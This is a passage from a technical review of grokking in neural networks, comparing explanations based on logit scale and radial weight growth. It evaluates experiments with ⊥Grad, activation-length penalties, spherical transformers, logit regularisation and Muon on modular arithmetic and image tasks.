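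The same argument makes the result less surprising. If a network is nearly homogeneous and its norm is fixed, choosing a different fixed norm is almost equivalent to changing the temperature. The experiment confirms that the remaining differences, including the lower effective learning rate, have a small effect. It does not show that the logits would still matter as much if the network could change its norm freely.

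Truong also trained networks with every combination of four norms and three temperatures. The effective logit scale alone accounted for 97% of the variation in the logarithm of the grokking time, and adding ρ as a second predictor raised this by only one or two percentage points. This relationship is strong, but it is weaker evidence of a cause than the temperature test because the logit scale is again measured at grokking. Individual results also depart from the trend. For p = 59, raising ρ from 1 to 1.05 at τ = 1 increased the logit scale by 4% and the grokking time by 62%, whereas the overall trend implies an increase in time of about 13%.

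Two further experiments by Truong show that the logit scale does not fully explain the delay. In one, Truong kept the total norm at its critical value but moved some of it from the embedding to the output layer. At the largest shift for p = 59, networks grokked in a median of about 1,825 steps instead of 3,962, although their logit scale barely changed, from 24.5 to 24.8. The median of 1,825 excludes three of the 12 runs, which did not grok in time. The delay therefore also depends on how the norm is divided between layers, perhaps because this changes how fast each layer learns.

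The other experiment repeated the temperature test on a transformer without normalisation. Raising the norm by 15% lengthened its grokking time from 1,238 to 16,112 steps, and a temperature of 1.7 cut this to 3,462. Temperature affected the delay here too, but the measured logit scale did not track it. The scale was 208 in the baseline run, which grokked first, and 165 in the run that grokked last. Truong attributes this to erratic logits and gives no recovery fraction for the transformer. The finding that one measure of the logits predicts the delay therefore applies only to the simpler network.

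### Squared error and lazy training

With squared error, the network has to match fixed targets, so the logit scale at grokking stays close to 1 at any temperature. Raising the norm by 15% still delayed grokking, but by less than under cross-entropy:

| Squared error | p = 59 | p = 97 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1,175 | 850 |
| ρ = 1.15, τ = 1 | 2,225 | 1,412 |
| ρ = 1.15, τ = 1.5 | 1,700 | 1,150 |
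| ρ = 1.15, τ = 1.7 | 1,550 | 1,088 |

Truong concludes that under squared error the norm acts through some route other than the logit scale. The times in the table make the contrast between the losses less sharp, because a temperature of 1.5 still removed about half of the extra steps. Truong treats this remainder cautiously. For p = 97, about two-thirds of the temperature's effect was on memorisation, and the temperature also changes the task that the network has to solve:

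(z/τ − t)² = (z − τt)²/τ²

Dividing the output z by τ is thus equivalent to multiplying the target t by τ and dividing the loss by τ².

Raising the temperature scales down the outputs. This connects the temperature test to the lazy-training account of Kumar and colleagues, in which outputs that are large compared with the targets delay the learning of new features. *Position* (2025), which studies simplified linear models, recommends either scaling down the outputs or scaling up the targets to avoid lazy training, and reports that doing so removes the grokking delay.

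Truong's results therefore have two possible explanations. Large logits may delay grokking under cross-entropy because they saturate the softmax, which leaves little gradient, or because they keep the network in the lazy regime. Laziness can also occur under squared error, where there is no softmax to saturate, so it might explain why the temperature still had some effect there. Under cross-entropy, both effects could contribute. The temperature test shows that the scale of the logits matters, but it doesn't show how that scale slows the turning of the weights.

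### A rounding error that seems to speed up grokking

The clamp can make logits large enough for Softmax Collapse, so Truong repeated two of the runs for p = 59 in float64:

| Held norm | Collapsed examples in float32 | Grokking time, float32 | Grokking time, float64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = 1.15 | 0% | 12,750 | 12,160 |
| ρ = 1.25 | 31% | 25,400 | Not within 60,000 |

At ρ = 1.15, precision made little difference, so rounding does not explain the delay in the temperature test. At ρ = 1.25, the float32 networks grokked much sooner than the more precise ones, which suggests that the collapse sped up grokking.

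This is the opposite of Barron and colleagues' result, where correcting the rounding error made networks grok sooner. Unlike those networks, clamped networks stay at a norm where the exact gradient is extremely small, so errors in the gradient might move the weights more than the true gradient would, much as slingshots can restart learning. Truong did not test this explanation, and the comparison covers only one modulus and one norm with substantial collapse.

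The audit also weakens the case for the delay law at large norms. Truong and colleagues had found that the exponential held up to ρ = 1.25, where it predicts a delay nearly seven times the baseline. The float32 result matches this, but the float64 networks took more than 16 times the baseline. The apparent slowdown in the law at ρ = 1.30 might also be partly due to rounding. Truong therefore fits the law only up to ρ = 1.15, where collapse was absent.

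### Networks that generalise while their norm rises

Several experiments show that grokking does not require a falling norm. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports grokking on modular addition and subtraction with Adam and no weight decay, while the weight norm rose throughout training. Delayed generalisation can also persist without weight decay in the theoretical model of *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, although regularisation can change how long the delay lasts. Networks trained with StableMax behaved similarly.

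These results show that grokking can occur without a fall in the norm, but they do not contradict the delay law, under which a larger norm postpones grokking without preventing it. The logit-scale account fits the StableMax case particularly well, because StableMax compresses large logits.

In *Progress Measures for Grokking on Real-world Tasks*, Golechha (2024) trained a three-layer ReLU network on 1,000 images of handwritten digits, starting from unusually large weights. In the standard experiment, the norm falls as the network groks. Golechha instead rewarded larger weights by subtracting δ||θ||² from the loss, with δ = 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. The norm kept rising, and the network still grokked.

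Such a tiny reward can work because of how Adam scales its steps. The reward's gradient is −4 × 10⁻¹⁰ times each weight. If the other gradients become negligible, Adam divides this by approximately ε, usually 10⁻⁸, so each step enlarges the weights by a fraction equal to 0.04 times the learning rate. The weight decay of 0.01, which Golechha left on, shrinks them by 0.01 times the learning rate. Weight decay was thus present but outweighed by the reward in this experiment, which Truong and colleagues cite as grokking without weight decay.

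The experiment is strong evidence against the idea that networks generalise only within a low range of norms. Its implications for the logits are less clear, because Golechha describes the loss as cross-entropy in the text but lists squared error among the hyperparameters. If the loss was squared error, the targets limited the outputs while the norm grew, so the rise in the norm need not have enlarged the logits. That is compatible with Truong's account but does not explain what determined the delay. If the loss was cross-entropy, we would need to know the size of the logits, which Golechha does not report. On a second task, classifying film reviews, the norm fell in the usual way.

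In *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025) replaced weight decay with a penalty on either the sum of the absolute values of the weights (the L1 norm) or the sum of the singular values of the weight matrices (the nuclear norm). They trained networks on addition modulo 97 with 40% of the pairs, and the networks grokked with both penalties. With the L1 penalty, the ordinary weight norm rose even as the networks generalised.

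They also proved that, under certain conditions on the training loss, any such penalty can produce the same two phases as weight decay. The slow second phase takes a number of steps proportional to 1/(αβ), where α is the learning rate and β is the strength of the penalty. If weights with a low penalty generalise, the result is grokking.

The logit-scale account is consistent with the modular addition experiment. Larger logits generally require larger weights, so an L1 penalty also restrains the logits, even if the ordinary norm rises for a while. Notsawo and colleagues do not report the logits, so this explanation is only a possibility.

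### A norm that falls without generalisation

Notsawo and colleagues also found cases in which a falling norm did not lead to generalisation. In one task, a linear model trained with squared error had to recover a list of numbers, most of them zero, from too few measurements. With an L1 penalty, the model first fitted the measurements and much later found the correct list. With weight decay and large initial weights, the error also dropped suddenly as the norm fell, but the model never found the correct list.

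An example with two unknowns shows why. Suppose the correct values are (1, 0), and the only measurement is 2a₁ + a₂ = 2. Many other pairs of values fit this measurement:

| Values | How training gets there | Norm | Distance from correct values |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 4) | Starting point | 4.12 | 4.47 |
| (0.8, 0.4) | Weak weight decay | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| (1, 0) | Weak L1 penalty | 1.00 | 0 |

Weight decay moves the model to the fitting solution with the smallest norm, (0.8, 0.4). The error stops falling at a tenth of its initial value, which might look like successful generalisation on a graph. Reaching the correct solution would require the norm to rise from 0.89 to 1. The L1 penalty favours the correct solution because the absolute values of its weights sum to 1, compared with 1.2 for (0.8, 0.4).

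Logit scale cannot explain the delay in this case because the task has no softmax. Weight decay fails however long training continues, because the solution with the smallest norm is wrong. Under the L1 penalty, the delay comes from slow movement among solutions that already fit the data. Large logits are therefore at most one cause of delayed generalisation.

### Sparse subnetworks that skip the delay

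In *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking*, Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2023) argue that the delay depends on finding a good arrangement of the network's connections. They trained a network on addition modulo 67 until it generalised, then removed all but the 40% of its weights with the largest absolute values. They reset the remaining weights to their initial values and trained again. This subnetwork, which they call a grokked ticket, learned the training and test examples at nearly the same time.

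Removing weights also lowers the norm, so the researchers trained full networks with initial weights scaled down to the same norm. These took much longer to generalise than the grokked tickets. Other sparse subnetworks, chosen before training by standard methods, did worse than the full network. The advantage of the grokked tickets must therefore come from which connections remain.

The comparison is weaker evidence against the norm account than it first appears, because Minegishi and colleagues matched only the initial norm and did not hold the norm or the logits equal throughout training. Truong and colleagues found that starting with a low norm hardly affects the grokking time, because training soon returns the norm to its usual value. In Minegishi and colleagues' runs, too, the norms of the different networks later converged.

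Still, the scale of the logits cannot easily explain this result. It may affect how fast the weights turn, but the delay also depends on how far they have to turn. A grokked ticket starts closer to a solution because Minegishi and colleagues selected its connections using a network that had already learned the rule. The experiment thus shows that the right structure can remove the delay, but it does not show that finding this structure causes the delay in ordinary training.

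Another test started from a network that had memorised its training set. Training then only chose which weights to remove, without changing the values of the others. Test accuracy reached 92% after 2,000 epochs, compared with 95% after 1,000 epochs of ordinary training with weight decay. Removing weights can therefore turn a memorised solution into one that mostly generalises. But it also lowers the norm of the weights in use and can change the logits, so this test does not separate the effect of structure from that of scale.

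*Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (2026) compares all three factors. Its experiments added a second loss that pushed the network's internal representations towards the true structure of the task. This raised the weight norm from about 50 to between 105 and 150, yet some networks generalised unusually early. The fastest run generalised after 2,000 epochs, 2.75 times sooner than a run with the same random seed and no extra loss. When networks trained with ordinary cross-entropy had to follow the same rising norms, their logits grew to about 10,000 and none of the 15 runs generalised.

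The contrast supports the logit-scale account, since the extra loss kept the networks' confidence at around 0.6 to 0.7 despite their large weights. But a version of the loss with shuffled structure also prevented saturation, and none of those 20 runs generalised, so small logits were not sufficient. The shuffled loss may itself have obstructed learning by pushing the representations towards a meaningless structure, so these runs do not show how a network with equally small logits and no other constraint would behave.

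## Experiments that remove radial growth

Truong held the weight norm fixed only after networks had memorised their training data. If radial growth causes the grokking delay, preventing it from the first training step should remove the delay. Researchers have tried this by editing the gradient, controlling the length of hidden activations and penalising the logits. On modular arithmetic, these changes often speed up grokking severalfold or more. But each also changes something other than radial growth, so it is hard to say what causes the speedup.

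### ⊥Grad

⊥Grad, also written OrthoGrad, is the optimiser that Prieto and colleagues designed to prevent naïve loss minimisation. Each step has three parts:

1. Compute the gradient g of the training loss.
2. Subtract its projection on the weights, (⟨g, θ⟩/||θ||²)·θ, to leave the tangential component g_tan.
3. Update the weights with θ ← θ − η·g_tan.

Suppose the weights are θ = (3, 4) and the gradient is (−1, −2). Their dot product is −11 and the squared norm is 25, so the projection is −11/25 × (3, 4) = (−1.32, −1.76). Subtracting it leaves (0.32, −0.24), which is perpendicular to the weights because 0.32 × 3 − 0.24 × 4 = 0. The squared length of the gradient is 5, and the radial part accounts for 4.84 of that, or about 97%. At a learning rate of 0.1, the two methods give:

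| Method | New weights | New norm |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (3.1, 4.2) | 5.22 |
| ⊥Grad | (2.968, 4.024) | 5.0002 |

The shortened step still lowers the loss. A small step along −g_tan changes the loss by about −η⟨g, g_tan⟩. Since g = g_rad + g_tan and the two parts are perpendicular, ⟨g, g_tan⟩ = ||g_tan||², which is positive unless g_tan is zero. Prieto and colleagues conclude that every nonzero g_tan gives a descent direction. In the example, the loss falls by about 0.016 with ⊥Grad and about 0.5 with the full gradient, so the immediate improvement is 97% smaller with ⊥Grad.

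The norm still grows slightly, because a perpendicular step adds η²||g_tan||² to the squared norm. An inequality from Hedges (2025), in *Orthogonal Gradient Descent Improves Neural Calibration*, limits the total growth. For a smooth loss and a small enough learning rate, each step lowers the loss by at least ½η||g_tan||². Cross-entropy cannot fall below zero, so the squared norm can grow by at most 2η times the initial loss over all of training. A network that initially assigns equal probability to 113 classes has a loss of log 113, or about 4.7, so at η = 0.1 its squared norm would grow by less than 1.

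With plain gradient descent, ⊥Grad keeps the weight norm close to its initial value. Lyle and colleagues did much the same by rescaling the weights, and their networks also grokked quickly.

Hedges used the inequality to argue that the weights converge to a point where the gradient is parallel to them. The proof shows that the squared step lengths have a finite sum, but this does not guarantee convergence. For example, steps of length 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on have a finite sum of squares, but their total length is infinite. The proof does show that g_tan shrinks to zero. In a homogeneous network, no small change in the direction of the weights would then lower the loss noticeably. A network that has only memorised its training data could also reach such a point, so the result does not imply that ⊥Grad leads to generalisation.

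### What the projection leaves in place

Combining ⊥Grad with Adam weakens the guarantee, because Prieto and colleagues project the gradient before Adam rescales it, and the rescaling can turn the update away from the perpendicular. On its first step, Adam divides each entry of the gradient by its own absolute value. If the weights are (3, 4) and the projected gradient is (0.32, −0.24), Adam turns the gradient into (1, −1). The weights then move by η(−1, 1), which has a cosine of 0.14 with (3, 4) and so points slightly outward. Without the projection, they would move by η(1, 1), with a cosine of 0.99. The projection removes most of the outward movement in this case, but removing all of it would require projecting the update after Adam's rescaling.

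The implementation also differs from the published definition. According to Hedges, it projects each layer's gradient separately and then stretches the result to the length of that layer's original gradient. In the example, the stretching multiplies (0.32, −0.24) by 5.6, giving (1.79, −1.34). At a cosine of 0.9, which Prieto and colleagues measured in output layers, it would multiply the tangential component by 2.3.

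So the implemented ⊥Grad both removes radial growth and turns the weights further at each step. With plain gradient descent, the extra turning amounts to a higher learning rate. Adam would cancel a constant stretching factor, but removing the radial part already means that more of each Adam step turns the weights.

The stretching also makes it harder for training to converge. As the gradient becomes almost radial, g_tan shrinks, but the implemented step keeps the length of the full gradient. Hedges proved that if this version converges, it does so at a point where the gradient is either zero or exactly radial, and suspects that it often fails to converge at a fixed learning rate.

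Projecting layer by layer does have an advantage. It prevents the last layer from growing on its own, which a single projection of the full weight vector would not. But some NLM directions remain. Consider a two-layer ReLU network without biases whose two hidden neurons have the following norms:

| | Incoming norms | Outgoing norms | Product for each neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 2, 2 |
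| After | 1.58, 1.58 | 1.58, 1.58 | 2.5, 2.5 |

Each layer has a squared norm of 5 in both rows, yet every logit grows by 25% for every input if the directions of each neuron's weights stay the same. This growth meets Prieto and colleagues' definition of naïve loss minimisation, although they write that ⊥Grad prevents it altogether. Fixing the layer norms limits such growth but doesn't eliminate it.

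### Grokking without the delay

Prieto and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on subtraction modulo 113 with ⊥SGD, the version of ⊥Grad based on stochastic gradient descent. The model reached 100% test accuracy within 400 iterations. They also combined ⊥Grad with AdamW. Models trained with either version had no initial phase of overfitting, whereas those trained with the standard optimisers usually made no progress on the test set without weight decay.

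Another experiment compared ⊥Grad with tuned weight decay in a network with two hidden layers. Stronger decay shortened the delay before generalisation up to a point, but a weight decay of 8 prevented the network from generalising fully. The network trained with ⊥Grad and no weight decay grokked sooner than the best network trained with decay. Its accuracy on the training data and on unseen data reached 100% at almost the same time, whereas the networks with decay still fitted the training set first and generalised later.

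This is good evidence that changing the radial part of training can remove the delay. The comparison with weight decay is also fairer than one with an untreated network, which often fails to grok in this setting. The result does not show how much of the gain comes from smaller logits and how much from larger turns. One could test this by training with an ordinary optimiser at a learning rate that turns the weights as far per step as ⊥Grad does, while letting the norm grow.

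⊥Grad acts from the start of training, when the network still misclassifies many examples and outward movement is not yet an NLM direction. It may therefore steer the network away from memorisation as well as prevent later growth. Applying the projection only after memorisation would test the claim about the delay more directly.

### Larger benchmarks and independent tests

Prieto and colleagues also tried both of their methods on standard image and text datasets. They trained ResNet18, an image network, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and the language model GPT-2 Small on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The table gives accuracy in per cent. For WikiText-103, a prediction counts as correct if the right token is among the five most likely.

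| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | WikiText-103 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard cross-entropy | 87.17 | 59.98 | 69.33 | 60.48 |
| StableMax | 87.01 | 60.63 | 65.87 | 51.85 |
| ⊥Grad | 87.22 | 62.69 | 68.95 | 59.64 |

⊥Grad showed a clear benefit only on CIFAR-100, where it beat the standard method by 2.7 points, with standard deviations of 0.4 or less. It was slightly worse on ImageNet and WikiText-103. StableMax, which fixes the rounding error in small networks, was 3.5 points worse than the standard method on ImageNet and 8.6 points worse on WikiText-103.

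The architecture explains part of this. In ResNet18, batch normalisation follows every convolution, so the convolutional weights are scale-invariant and their gradients are already perpendicular to them. ⊥Grad can therefore change little outside the final layer. The language model trained for only one epoch and was far from fitting its data, so scaling up all its logits would not reliably have lowered the loss.

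Hedges tested ⊥Grad independently on a tenth of CIFAR-10, or 500 images per class, with 20 runs of ResNet18 and five of the larger WideResNet-28-10:

| | ResNet18, SGD | ResNet18, ⊥Grad | WideResNet, SGD | WideResNet, ⊥Grad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 75.2% | 75.3% | 78.5% | 79.0% |
| Test loss | 1.26 | 1.19 | 1.05 | 0.88 |
| Mean largest logit | 13.6 | 13.0 | 12.1 | 8.7 |

⊥Grad made the logits smaller and lowered the test loss but did not significantly change accuracy. ResNet18's final weight norm was almost the same with SGD (79.69) and ⊥Grad (79.72). One would expect this if most of the norm belongs to scale-invariant weights, which the projection barely affects.

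The calibration results also suggest that logit scale plays a role. In a well-calibrated network, for example, 70% of the predictions made with 70% confidence are correct. Hedges divided each ResNet18's logits by the temperature that gave the best calibration, which was 2.80 for SGD and 2.66 for ⊥Grad. Both methods then had a calibration error of 0.015.

In a longer run of 1,000 epochs, SGD reached 70.5% accuracy on clean test images and ⊥Grad 65.8%, though ⊥Grad did better on heavily corrupted images. Hedges ran each method only once at this length. A separate comparison over ten seeds found no significant difference between ⊥Grad with and without the stretching step. This is weak evidence about grokking, because gradients that are already nearly perpendicular need little stretching.

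*Orthogonal Gradient Constraints Shape Noisy-Label Memorization Dynamics*, from ICML 2026, tested ⊥Grad on image datasets with some wrong training labels. On small subsets of MNIST, the projection reduced memorisation of wrong labels and raised test accuracy, most clearly in convolutional networks. The effect was strongest when the original gradient had a substantial radial part. With more data, gradients were already nearly perpendicular to the weights, so the projection had less effect. On CIFAR-10, the projection changed the course of training, but ResNet18 still eventually memorised the wrong labels.

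These tests limit how far one can generalise from modular arithmetic. They are weaker evidence about the cause of grokking, since none of these image experiments has a long delay to remove. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) compared methods on grokking tasks (XOR, MNIST, modular addition and sparse parity). It tested ⊥Grad against Grokfast, which amplifies selected parts of the gradient, and its own method, GrokAlign, which is meant to make networks learn new features sooner. GrokAlign accelerated grokking most. If lazy training is the main obstacle, as the paper argues, ⊥Grad may help by ending it sooner.

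### Penalising the length of hidden activations

Tiwari and colleagues control the size of the hidden activations instead of the weights. For a hidden layer with d neurons and activations h, they add the following penalty to the loss:

(λ/d)·(||h|| − √d)²

Its gradient with respect to h points along h. It shortens activations longer than √d and lengthens shorter ones. With 512 neurons, the target length √d is about 22.6.

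They trained a ReLU network with this penalty on addition modulo 97, using half of the pairs. The table gives the average epoch at which test accuracy rose above 90% and stayed there:

| Method | Epoch |
|---|---|
| Weight decay of 0.001 | Not within 100,000 |
| Dropout | 22,000 |
| Weight decay of 0.1 | 15,540 |
| Penalty on squared activations, without a target | 15,000 |
| Penalty with target √d | 2,460 |

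The last method was 6.3 times faster than what Tiwari and colleagues call strong weight decay. However, many grokking experiments use a decay of 1, which is ten times stronger, and in Prieto and colleagues' similar network only a decay of 8 prevented full generalisation. If the delay is inversely proportional to the decay, as Truong and colleagues found in their transformers, a decay of 1 would reduce the 15,540 epochs to about 1,600, fewer than with the penalty. This extrapolation may not hold for this network, but the lack of a comparison with stronger decay is important.

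Tiwari and colleagues also tuned the penalty more thoroughly than weight decay, reporting the best of six penalty strengths but testing only two decay values. A second table in the paper gives 6,167 epochs for what appears to be the same network, task and penalty, which would reduce the advantage over a decay of 0.1 to a factor of 2.5. Their comparison with Adam without weight decay does not depend on the choice of decay strength. In that comparison, the penalty reduced the grokking time from 78,000 epochs to 9,200.

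In transformers the gains were smaller, partly because LayerNorm already controls the size of activations:

| LayerNorm | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not within 100,000 | 14,500 |
| Without learned gain or bias | 8,000 | 5,200 |
| With learned gain and bias | 7,500 | 4,200 |

LayerNorm alone helped more than the penalty alone, and the two together worked best. Tiwari and colleagues compare the 5,200 epochs with a strong-decay baseline of 8,000. However, that baseline has the same mean and standard deviation as the LayerNorm run above, and their description of the transformer set-up implies a decay of only 0.001, so the comparison may not involve strong decay at all. In a transformer with about 10 million parameters learning three-digit addition, the penalty reduced the time to generalise from 22,500 steps to 9,800.

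Tiwari and colleagues also measured how much of the gradient for the hidden activations was radial. With the penalty, the radial share was about 0.15 times that expected for a random direction. But they measured the gradient of the total loss, which includes the penalty. When the penalty balances the outward push of cross-entropy, the radial part of the total gradient is close to zero. The small share therefore shows that the penalty works as designed, but cross-entropy may still have been pushing outward.

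The penalty does not limit the output weights, so the logits can still grow through the last layer. It also leads the network to make better use of its hidden dimensions and flattens the loss around the final weights. Tiwari and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot attribute the faster grokking to any one of these changes, and call their evidence correlational.

### A transformer confined to a sphere

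In *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (March 2026), Yıldırım fixes the length of the hidden states exactly. The transformer divides its hidden state by its length before each block and after each addition to the residual stream, so the state always has length one. The unembedding vectors also have length one. The logit for class k is ten times the cosine between the final state and that class's unembedding vector:

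z_k = 10·cos(h, w_k)

Every logit therefore lies between −10 and 10, whatever the size of the weights, so the network cannot make its gradient vanish by enlarging its outputs. If the 113 unembedding vectors were spread as evenly as possible and every final state matched the correct class's vector, the margin would be about 10.1. The wrong classes would still share about 0.5% of the probability, enough to avoid Softmax Collapse and keep a usable gradient.

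The network trained on 30% of the pairs modulo 113, with ten runs per setting. The table gives mean epochs to generalisation:

| Network | Addition, learning rate 0.0001 | Addition, learning rate 0.0006 | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm, weight decay 1 | 54,160 | 7,800 | 28,220 |
| Sphere, weight decay 1 | 2,400 | 1,560 | 2,320 |
| Sphere, no weight decay | 2,480 | 820 | 2,200 |

On the sphere, training and test accuracy rose together, so there was no separate memorisation phase. The network still used the periodic features found in other grokked networks. Keeping only the five strongest frequencies preserved more than 99% of test accuracy.

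The apparent size of the benefit depends on the learning rate. Without weight decay, the sphere was 22 times faster than LayerNorm at the lower rate and about 10 times faster at the higher one. For addition, the baselines also lacked the fixed logit scale. For multiplication, all the networks had normalised unembedding vectors and a fixed temperature, and the sphere was still about 13 times faster. The multiplication result is therefore better evidence than the addition result that the length of the hidden state itself matters.

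*Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* (November 2026) varied the projection onto the sphere, the normalisation of the output weights, the logit scale and the weight decay to separate their effects. Without the projection, all ten runs with normalised output weights, a logit scale of 10 and weight decay still grokked, after an average of 9,420 epochs. But the projection made grokking 8 to 37 times faster in the four matched settings where at least one run grokked with it and at least one without it. These factors compare only successful runs, so they don't account for how often networks failed.

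The result complicates the logit-scale account. Controlling the outputs was enough for grokking in some settings, but fixing the hidden state sped it up further. The projection may help by keeping the effective learning rate high, by removing a way to memorise, or by favouring the circular representations that suit modular addition. In the last case, the benefit would be specific to the task.

Yıldırım tested this with the composition of permutations of five objects, where the order of the two inputs matters. Each network trained on 30% of the table for up to 100,000 epochs. LayerNorm and RMS normalisation each succeeded in eight of ten runs, after averages of about 39,900 and 38,250 epochs. The sphere failed in all ten runs, with and without weight decay. Its training accuracy reached 100%, but test accuracy stayed near chance.

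The sphere kept both hidden states and logits from growing, so this failure shows that a network can memorise and remain stuck even without either kind of growth. Yıldırım attributes the failure to a mismatch between the sphere and the more complicated structures that networks use for permutations. The fixed temperature of 10 might also have been unsuitable for this task. In either case, the experiment does not show that radial growth is harmless on permutations, because the constraint may have introduced a new obstacle while removing the old one. Testing ⊥Grad on the same task would help separate the effects of radial growth from those of the constraint, because ⊥Grad leaves hidden states free to vary in length.

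### Penalising the logits

The most direct way to stop outputs from growing is to penalise their size. When Prieto and colleagues added the norm of the logits to the loss, their network grokked without any other regularisation. With this penalty, the loss is lowest at a finite logit scale. For logits in the proportions (2, 1, 0), with the first class correct, adding 0.01 times their norm to the cross-entropy stops the growth at a margin of about 3.8. A penalty a hundred times weaker stops it at about 8.4. Both margins are far below the float32 threshold for Softmax Collapse.

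The penalty leaves the weights free to grow as long as the logits stay small, so it isolates the outputs better than weight decay does. But it may also change which solution the network learns. Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization*, analysed this effect in linear classifiers with two classes. They write z for the logit multiplied by the correct label, +1 or −1, so that a positive z means a correct prediction. The loss on one example is

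(1 − α)·log(1 + exp(−z)) + α·f(z)

where f is a convex, symmetric penalty such as z², and α sets its strength. With α = 0.01 and f(z) = z², this loss is lowest at z ≈ 2.8. An example with a larger logit raises the loss, even though the classifier gets it right.

Training therefore tries to bring all the logits close to the same value, whereas ordinary cross-entropy eventually maximises the smallest margin. Suppose two directions of equal length give these logits on three training examples:

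| Direction | Logits | Smallest | Standard deviation divided by mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 4 | 1 | 0.71 |
| B | 0.9, 1.1, 1 | 0.9 | 0.08 |

Maximising the margin favours direction A, but clustering the logits favours B. Beck and colleagues proved that for normally distributed data, logit regularisation leads to the direction with the smallest ratio in the last column, which is the direction given by Fisher's linear discriminant, a classical method for separating two groups. In their experiments, the strength of the penalty strongly affected the weight norm but had little effect on the direction once the penalty was present.

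The change of direction can greatly reduce the data a classifier needs. In one model, each input consists of a signal that reveals the label exactly, plus noise in the other dimensions. The signal's direction gives every example the same logit, so the spread is zero. If there are more examples than dimensions, no other direction does this, and the regularised classifier finds the signal exactly. Without the penalty, the classifier needs about twice as many examples, because it can also use the noise to separate a smaller training set.

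Between these two thresholds, a weak penalty produces grokking. This fits the two-phase account of grokking under weight decay, with the penalty as the weak force in the slow phase. A logit penalty can therefore either cause or remove a delay in generalisation. Prieto and colleagues' networks grok with such a penalty, perhaps because the gradient no longer vanishes or because the penalty favours a different solution. Beck and colleagues' proofs cover only linear classifiers, so they do not settle which of these matters more in a deep network.

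Label smoothing is another example of logit regularisation in Beck and colleagues' framework. Prieto and colleagues' networks did not generalise fully with label smoothing, so a finite best scale for the logits is not always enough for full generalisation.

### Faster grokking without removing radial growth

Other methods shorten the delay without targeting the radial direction. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025) equalises the speed of learning along all singular directions of the gradient matrix, including those with weak gradients. On modular addition and multiplication, two-layer ReLU networks trained this way reached high test accuracy within a few epochs. These networks and the slower baselines all used cross-entropy and weight decay.

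Muon similarly equalises the singular values of its updates. *The Active Ingredient in Muon's Grokking* (2026) varied Muon's components separately and found that this equalisation, rather than the scaling of the updates, makes it grok faster than AdamW. This held for modular addition, subtraction and multiplication, and across learning rates.

Equalising an update's singular values does not remove outward movement. Suppose a weight matrix has 3 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the proposed update points exactly outward. Setting both of the update's singular values to the same number gives a step whose cosine with the weights is 0.89, so most of the movement is still radial. The main change is that the weaker direction grows faster relative to the stronger one. A network can apparently escape the delay by learning slow directions faster, even if its weights are free to grow.

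Yıldırım's second intervention replaces learned attention with a plain average over the three input tokens. It doesn't constrain the optimiser's directions or the size of the hidden states. Averaging suits modular addition, where the order of the numbers doesn't matter. With LayerNorm and a weight decay of 1, all ten networks reached 100% test accuracy, and training and test accuracy rose together. The same change didn't meaningfully speed up generalisation on permutations. Restricting what a network can compute may therefore remove the delay on a suitable task, even when radial growth is unrestricted.

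Comparisons between these methods also depend on how one measures grokking time. *The Active Ingredient in Muon's Grokking* specified in advance that it would record the first step at which test accuracy reached 95%. This favoured optimisers whose accuracy reached the threshold and then fell. A measure that also required stability reversed the ranking of the paper's own variant of Muon. Yıldırım's times for multiplication also record the first epoch at 95%, whereas Tiwari and colleagues require test accuracy to stay above 90%, so the two papers' speed-ups are not directly comparable.
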